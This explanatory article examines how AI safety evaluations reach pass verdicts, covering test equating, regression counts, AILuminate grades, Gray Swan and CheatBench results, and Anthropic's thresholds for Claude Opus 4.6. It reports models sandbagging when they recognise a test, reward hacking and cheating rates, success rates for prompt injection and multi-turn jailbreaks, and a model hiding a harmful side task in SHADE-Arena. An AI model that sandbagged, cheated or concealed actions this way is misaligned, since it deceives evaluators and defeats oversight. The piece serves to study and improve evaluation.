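Providers also change the filters around a model. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. If a provider tightened such a filter between two tests, the measured ability would fall even though the model had not changed. Evaluators could find the cause by reading the transcripts.

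The model itself may change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared responses from hosted models with saved responses to the same 500 items, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Comparing responses item by item can reveal a swapped model even when its score matches the original's, because two models with equal scores usually fail different items.

The comparison needs a baseline because a model doesn't always repeat its own answers. Models typically differed from their own earlier results on 2.8% of items when the judge was stable, and on 25% when the judge measured text similarity. One hosted model differed from its results of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, whereas resampling alone would change only 2.0%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour had changed. That conclusion depends on the 2.0% baseline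 being right for that model, because the 25% figure also came from TruthfulQA.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may act more safely when it recognises a test than it does with users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of this in the pattern of passes and failures. Their item response model predicts which items an AI model of a given ability should pass. If an AI model refuses subtle requests that most others answer, but answers blunt ones that nearly all refuse, its pattern is improbable even if its total score is ordinary.

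They tried this on models instructed to sandbag, which here means acting unusually safely during a test. Each model was told that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only on some items. With the alarm set to go off for 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 80% of the runs with caution on only some items, but only about a third of those with caution throughout. A model that is cautious throughout looks like an ordinary strict model. Comparing it with its own earlier results caught most of the remaining cases.

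All of this behaviour came from prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test models that had learned to sandbag in training. They warn that a scheming model could be harder to catch.

A 10% false-alarm rate also means many alarms will be wrong. If five of 100 models sandbag selectively and the alarm catches four, it will also go off for nine or ten of the other 95, so about 30% of the alarms will be right. A model with one real weakness, like Model A, might set it off too. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the model further rather than to fail it.

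### Changing items without favouring a model

Evaluators should report each verdict with the versions of the items, judge, model and pass criterion that produced it. When they change an item, they should keep the old version available. Epoch AI still hosts results for the uncorrected problems on a separate page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and has rescored a selection of notable models on the corrected set. Without rescored older models, nobody can tell whether a new model's higher score comes from the model or the corrections.

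Reviews need to continue after release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts faults in agent tests into errors in the reference solution, the scoring and the environment, and argues that a single review isn't enough. Models find new ways to complete a task, and the tests may wrongly reject these solutions.

Reviewers should check passes as well as failures. Suppose a model passes 92 of 100 items, but the judge wrongly failed three items and wrongly passed three others. If the evaluator reviews only the failures, the score rises to 95% and the model meets a 95% floor. Reviewing all 100 items leaves the score at 92%. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving.

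The rule for retiring an item should not depend on which model's score the item lowers. For example, the evaluator could retire an item if two reviewers independently find that a safe response can fail it or an unsafe one can pass it, and nobody can repair it. The reviewers should see the item, the grading instructions and some anonymous responses, but not which model is waiting for release. The evaluator then removes the item from every model's score, including the scores of models that passed it.

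Repairing a flawed item is often better than removing it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping medical questions that turn out to be unanswerable and changing the correct answer to an abstention. Removing items weakens the evidence. If a model passed all 299 items in a sub-test and the evaluator retires 20, the remaining 279 are too few to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

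### Equating two versions of a suite

Sometimes the evaluator replaces many items at once and the new set is harder. Exam boards have the same problem every year and use test equating to find which score on one version corresponds to a given score on another.

AI evaluators have an advantage over schools, because an old model can take the new version without having learned anything in between. Here are invented scores for five older models on two versions of a fraud sub-test:

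| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| P | 97% | 94% |
| Q | 96% | 92% |
| R | 94% | 90% |
| S | 92% | 87% |
| T | 91% | 87% |
| Average | 94% | 90% |

The new version is about four points harder. Mean equating, the simplest method, subtracts that difference from the threshold, so 95% on the old version becomes 91% on the new one. A new model that scores 93% then passes, because its score corresponds to 97% on the old version. It would have failed if the threshold had stayed at 95%.

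Linear equating also adjusts for how far apart the scores are. If *μ* is the average on each version and *σ* the standard deviation, an old score *x* corresponds to

*y* = *μ*(new) + (*σ*(new)/*σ*(old)) × (*x* − *μ*(old))

Scores are about 1.21 times as spread out on the new version, so a 95% threshold becomes 91.2%, close to the 91% that mean equating gives. But a 99% threshold becomes 96.0%, one point above the 95% from mean equating. The choice of method matters more for thresholds far from the models' average, and five models are too few to determine which method is better.

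If the old models are no longer available, the evaluator needs anchor items, a fixed set to run alongside both versions. Suppose last year's models averaged 94% on the old version and 90% on the anchors, while this year's models average 94% on both the new version and the anchors. This year's models did four points better on the anchors but scored the same on the suite. If the anchors represent the suite well, the new version is about four points harder, and the threshold again becomes 91%.

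Anchors have to stay private. If three of those four points came from a leak, the new version is only one point harder and the threshold should be 94%. The anchors should also cover the same hazards as the suite and include some items that current models fail, because saturated anchors can't show improvement.

Equating keeps a standard constant relative to earlier models, which may be the wrong goal. Suppose an operator set the pass threshold at 95% because more failures would cause too much harm, and the new items are harder because criminals have found better ways to ask for scam messages. The model will get those requests in use as well, so lowering the threshold to 91% would allow more harm than the operator agreed to. Equating suits a threshold based on a reference model or a previous release.

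### Counting regressions

Even when the items and the judge stay the same, equal totals can hide a decline, as the comparison of Model A with its predecessor showed. The evaluator can guard against this by limiting how many items may go from pass to fail. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) makes this count central to deciding whether to release a new version of an agent. In each round, software diagnoses the current version's failures and proposes one revised version, which then attempts the same tasks. If the revised version fails too many tasks that the current one passed, the method discards it, even if its total is higher.

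On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the first revision fixed 38 tasks and broke four, so the method accepted it. The third fixed 42 and broke 28, and the method rejected it even though the total rose by 14 tasks. If it had fixed only 28, the total would not have changed, and the problem would have been visible only in the count of broken tasks.

Zhang also tried the method without this check on WebArena, a test of web tasks. The final score on unseen tasks was slightly higher (35.0% against 34.2%), but regressions during development rose from 18 to 95. These figures need some caution because the counts and the scores are inconsistent. Both versions started from the same agent, and fixes minus regressions come to 196 with the check and 135 without it, yet the version without the check scored higher on the development tasks where Zhang counted them (81.0% against 78.5%).

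Some regressions only reflect variation between runs, so a limit of zero could block nearly every release. The evaluator can run the old version twice, count the items that pass the first time and fail the second, and use that count to help set the limit.

Past failures should stay in the suite as regression items, as Song requires for real incidents, but in a sub-test with its own floor near 100%. They don't belong in the mean, because developers have usually fixed them already and a new model will pass almost all of them. Adding 200 such items to Model B's suite, all passed, would raise its score from 94.0% to 95.0% (1,140 of 1,200), so it would pass the suite without being any safer.

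## Judging a published claim that a model passed

A reader who saw only that Model B had passed with 95.0% wouldn't know that someone had added 200 easy items to its suite. Most published verdicts omit this kind of detail. They appear as a grade on a website, a percentage in a news story, or a sentence in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. "Passed" can mean quite different things, and while some schemes let readers see how a model earned its verdict, others show very little.

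### AILuminate's overall grade

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. A group of judge models marks each response as violating the rules or not. The score is the percentage of violating responses, so lower is better.

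Ghosh and colleagues wanted one overall grade that people without technical training could use to decide whether to release or buy a system. Four of the five possible grades compare the system with a reference.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate |
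| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, so that many people can run them. Ghosh and colleagues take the worse of the two scores, both overall and for each hazard.

The overall grade is a compensatory rule because it pools all the responses. If the reference violates the rules 1% of the time, a system needs an overall violation rate below 1.5% to get a Good. If the 12 hazards have equal numbers of prompts and all the violations fall in one of them, that hazard's rate can be just under 12 × 1.5% = 18%. For a Very Good, the overall rate must be below 0.5%, so the rate for one hazard can still be just under 6%.

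Each hazard's weight is its share of the prompts, so readers need the number of prompts per hazard to work out the highest violation rate a grade allows in any one hazard. A hazard with 5% of the prompts could have a violation rate of almost 30% in a system graded Good.

AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, which would reveal the problem. If the reference rate for the weak hazard is also 1%, a rate near 18% is well within the Poor range. But a Poor grade on weapons doesn't cap the overall grade, so a system can still be rated Good overall.

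MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the public results page for version 1.0, lists 15 systems from 2024 or earlier. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Each system has a single overall grade and a link to a detailed report, which anyone with a particular use in mind should read.

The list also shows why the exact name of the system matters. Mistral Large is rated Fair when used alone and Good with a filter on its output. Someone who installs the model without the filter can't rely on the better grade.

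A system's relative grade can also change even if the system stays the same. A system with 1.2% violations is graded Good if the reference rate is 1%, but Fair if better small models bring the reference rate down to 0.6%. If the small models all do badly on one hazard and the reference rate there is 10%, a system can violate the rules almost 15% of the time on that hazard and still be graded Good for it. MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk compared with the reference, not an absence of risk.

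Errors by the judges also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to avoid passing harmful responses, so the judges flag many safe ones. They consider these false flags the largest source of error they have seen, and acknowledge that the error band for one system can cover several grades. They argue that the same bias affects the reference system, which offsets much of the effect.

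The offset is only partial, so false alarms still pull every relative grade towards Good. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of safe responses and catch every harmful one. If the reference's true rate is 1% and another system's is 3%, the measured rates are about 2% and 4%, and the second system gets a Fair when it should get a Poor. A system with a true rate of 0.4% should get a Very Good, but it gets a Good because its measured rate is about 0.7 times the reference's.

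AILuminate sends each prompt on its own, while a real user can try again. In an exploratory study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of changes.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a larger comparison. Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, and the models' order changed between the two tests. These are four of the models, with the share of attacks that succeeded:

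| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +12.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | +55.2 points |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.0 points |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts and clearly worse in conversations. Cisco suggests a manual review before release for any model whose single-prompt and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models tested. If the rule covers only models with a higher rate in conversations, it would send GPT-5.4 to review but not Nova Micro, which did worse than GPT-5.4 on both tests. A rule that limits the difference also needs to limit each rate.

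### Gray Swan's separate benchmarks

The testing company Gray Swan reports its results separately. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and its home page showed no overall grade. Gray Swan writes the test items and keeps them private.

Different models lead on different benchmarks. On reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, iAfrica reported. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon.

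So each of the two leaders on prompt injection either finished eighth or lower on reward hacking or wasn't among the 20 models tested for it. An average of the two scores would be of little use to a company choosing an agent, because prompt injection matters more if the agent will read email from strangers, and reward hacking matters more if it will write code and check its own work.

Separate scores can still mislead someone who compares them directly. Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that an attacker gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons in one attempt. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection is the chance within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 19% over 15. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher.

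Each benchmark score is also an average. The reward-hacking score is the mean across 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4.0%. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% could come from almost exactly that pattern or from a little cheating in every scenario, which would be very different problems for a developer to fix.

Many results are missing. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon's has eight and so covers at most eight of the 17 benchmarks. Counting first places would favour the models with more results.

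The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs another test of cheating, CheatBench, which gives quite different figures from Gray Swan's benchmark, where an OpenAI model leads. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in CheatBench must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time.

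The two tests used different tasks and may have used different OpenAI models. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so the wording of the tasks could matter a great deal. A claim that a model "rarely cheats" is about one set of tasks, so the reader needs to know which tasks were used.

### Capability thresholds and Claude Opus 4.6

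When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, the verdict is usually whether it reached a capability threshold. Some developers have more than one threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert thresholds below the level it considers critical. Suppose the critical level is solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the alert threshold is 40%. A model that solves 45% has crossed a threshold but is still below the critical level, and a headline based on either fact alone would be true. The reader has to find out which threshold the verdict refers to and what the developer must do after an alert.

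Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how far a verdict can depart from test scores. In a risk report in February 2026, the month it released the model, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of this model, or any less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed that part of the report.

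According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, the argument depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 can't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

A model that saturates a dangerous-capability suite can do nearly everything the evaluator thought to test. Opus 4.6 passed such tests, which doesn't show that it could replace a researcher, because a researcher's job is harder than a set of short tasks. But failing them would have been good evidence that it couldn't, and the developer now has no test results to support that claim.

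Besides the survey, METR considered the system card, early results on a test called MirrorCode, and general impressions of the model in public use. It published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and each review lists how the two versions differ. Anyone who quotes METR's opinion should check which version it concerns.

Other parts of the system card have the same gap between result and conclusion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discusses SHADE-Arena, a test where the model has to carry out a harmful side task. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 had become better at not mentioning the side task. In the other two conditions it scored lower than before, which would normally be reassuring. Averaging the three conditions could have hidden the improvement under extended reasoning.

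Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not explain why it was confident that the lower scores reflected the model's real ability. He thinks Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process for making such decisions is breaking down.

Anthropic also had a judge model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Finding no cases in a sample of that size could rule out a rate above 0.3%, but only if the judge can detect them. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of more capable models.

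### Fixed thresholds or overall judgement

A fixed threshold would have prevented the shift from tests to opinions. Suppose Anthropic had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved more than 80% of its autonomy tests. The saturated tests would presumably have triggered them, regardless of what 16 employees thought. But the safeguards might have been unnecessary, since the tests had become too easy to be a valid measure of autonomy.

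Few developers have relied mainly on numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names xAI and Magic as exceptions whose policies strongly emphasise quantitative benchmarks. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewers object that xAI's policy covers few risks and doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Without a specified response, xAI's thresholds are weak pass criteria.

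Anthropic has moved further towards relying on judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 of its policy as promising a good argument for each release. "They decide what is a good argument," he objects. He accepts that a developer can't know every red line in advance, but thinks being unable to state any is a bad sign. The policy also requires a roadmap of safety measures, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than commitments.

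Even a long safety report can leave out the step from a test result to the conclusion that a model is safe. Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record by pointing to its delay of the Mythos model and its extensive reports and cards. The delay was a real sacrifice and the documents are real disclosures, but their length doesn't guarantee that they include that step.

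According to a heading in the same post, a METR review questioned a risk report's method but agreed that the risk is low. A verdict can be right even if the argument for it is weak, but the reader then has to trust the reviewer because the developer's evidence isn't enough.

Developers have since published more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but finds that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

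Anthropic also has a newer measure of whether a model can substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report gave scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Scores on this test can still rise, so it can show progress. But whether 62.8% is a warning depends on the threshold. Only Model 2 would exceed a threshold of 60%, and none of the three would exceed 65%, so a developer who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could get either answer.

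A fixed threshold is probably best used to trigger extra safeguards by default, rather than to settle the final decision. A developer who thought the result was a false alarm would have to publish the reasons and have an outsider review them. The developer could still use judgement, but could not quietly ignore a saturated test.

### Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026

Anthropic's recommendations for safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, address several of these problems. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's admission that "safer than its predecessor" means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

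Anthropic most wants developers to define what they intend to measure before testing, check AI judges against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. It also wants them to document the test set-up so others can reproduce the results, because details such as the order of multiple-choice answers can change a score.

A reader should look beyond an AI judge's reported agreement rate. Business Standard explains that a judge may call a response safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Judges may also favour longer answers or models from their own developer, so a reader should be more cautious when a company's own model judged its products.

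Anthropic also supports judging models on both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal. It gives the example of a model that could score well by refusing every question about suicide while failing to direct someone in danger to human help.

Anthropic fails a whole conversation if any reply in it is inappropriate. In its example, the user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and the plan for a romance scam emerges only gradually.

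The rule makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model fails 4.9% of conversations with five replies and 18.2% of those with 20. Judge errors add up too, as they do under pass^k. Two developers could use the same rule on equally safe models and report very different failure rates, so readers need the number of replies per conversation before they compare scores.

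### A checklist for readers

Readers can use the questions in the following table to judge a claim on a leaderboard, in a system card or in a company's announcement. The answers don't need to be perfect, but a missing answer limits what readers can conclude from the claim.

| What to find | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Sub-test scores | What was the lowest score, and on which hazard? |
| Item counts | How many different items does that score cover? |
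| Missing results | What went unscored, and would the verdict change if those items were failures? |
| Runs per item | Did the evaluator average the runs, take the best, or require a pass in all of them? |
| Judge error | Who judged the responses, and how often did people disagree with the verdicts, separately for passes and failures? |
| The rule | Which result would have made the model fail? |
| Date of the rule | Did the evaluator fix the rule and the items before seeing the results? |
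| Exceptions | Who can waive a failure, and did anyone do so? |

These questions are hard to apply to the determination on automated research for Claude Opus 4.6 because a survey replaced most of the tests, but they still work with small changes.

The saturated tests can't show that the model is below the threshold, so the reader should look for any test that it still failed and ask how closely that test resembles a researcher's job. The survey had only 16 respondents. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do the job, the formula for a sub-test with no failures implies that up to 17% of similar staff might have disagreed. A report from one researcher who had seen the model do a month of independent work would be stronger evidence than the opinions of 15 who had never tried it.

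**Missing results and repeat runs.** In a survey, the missing results are the people who didn't answer. Sixteen replies from 17 people would be more convincing than 16 from 100, particularly if the model's heaviest users were too busy to reply. Anthropic could repeat the survey after a few months of use, because people often need time to learn what a new model can do.

All the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, so they may have had a reason to understate its abilities, though enthusiastic users might well have overstated them. They also knew the job better than most outsiders. A useful check would be to give the model some real assignments for new researchers and have reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it.

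Two careful people could apply the standard "can't easily automate an entry-level job" differently. A reader should look for how many respondents had to say yes for Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and for evidence that Anthropic chose that number before sending out the survey. Without a number set in advance, divided responses could support either verdict.

The system card's changelog can show exceptions and later changes to a commitment. Anthropic changed the description of one commitment from "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models", explaining that this matched the wording in the Opus 4.5 card. The edit may just be a correction, but the new wording leaves out any model that surpasses Opus 4.5 without counting as a frontier model, so a reader also needs to know who decides which models count.
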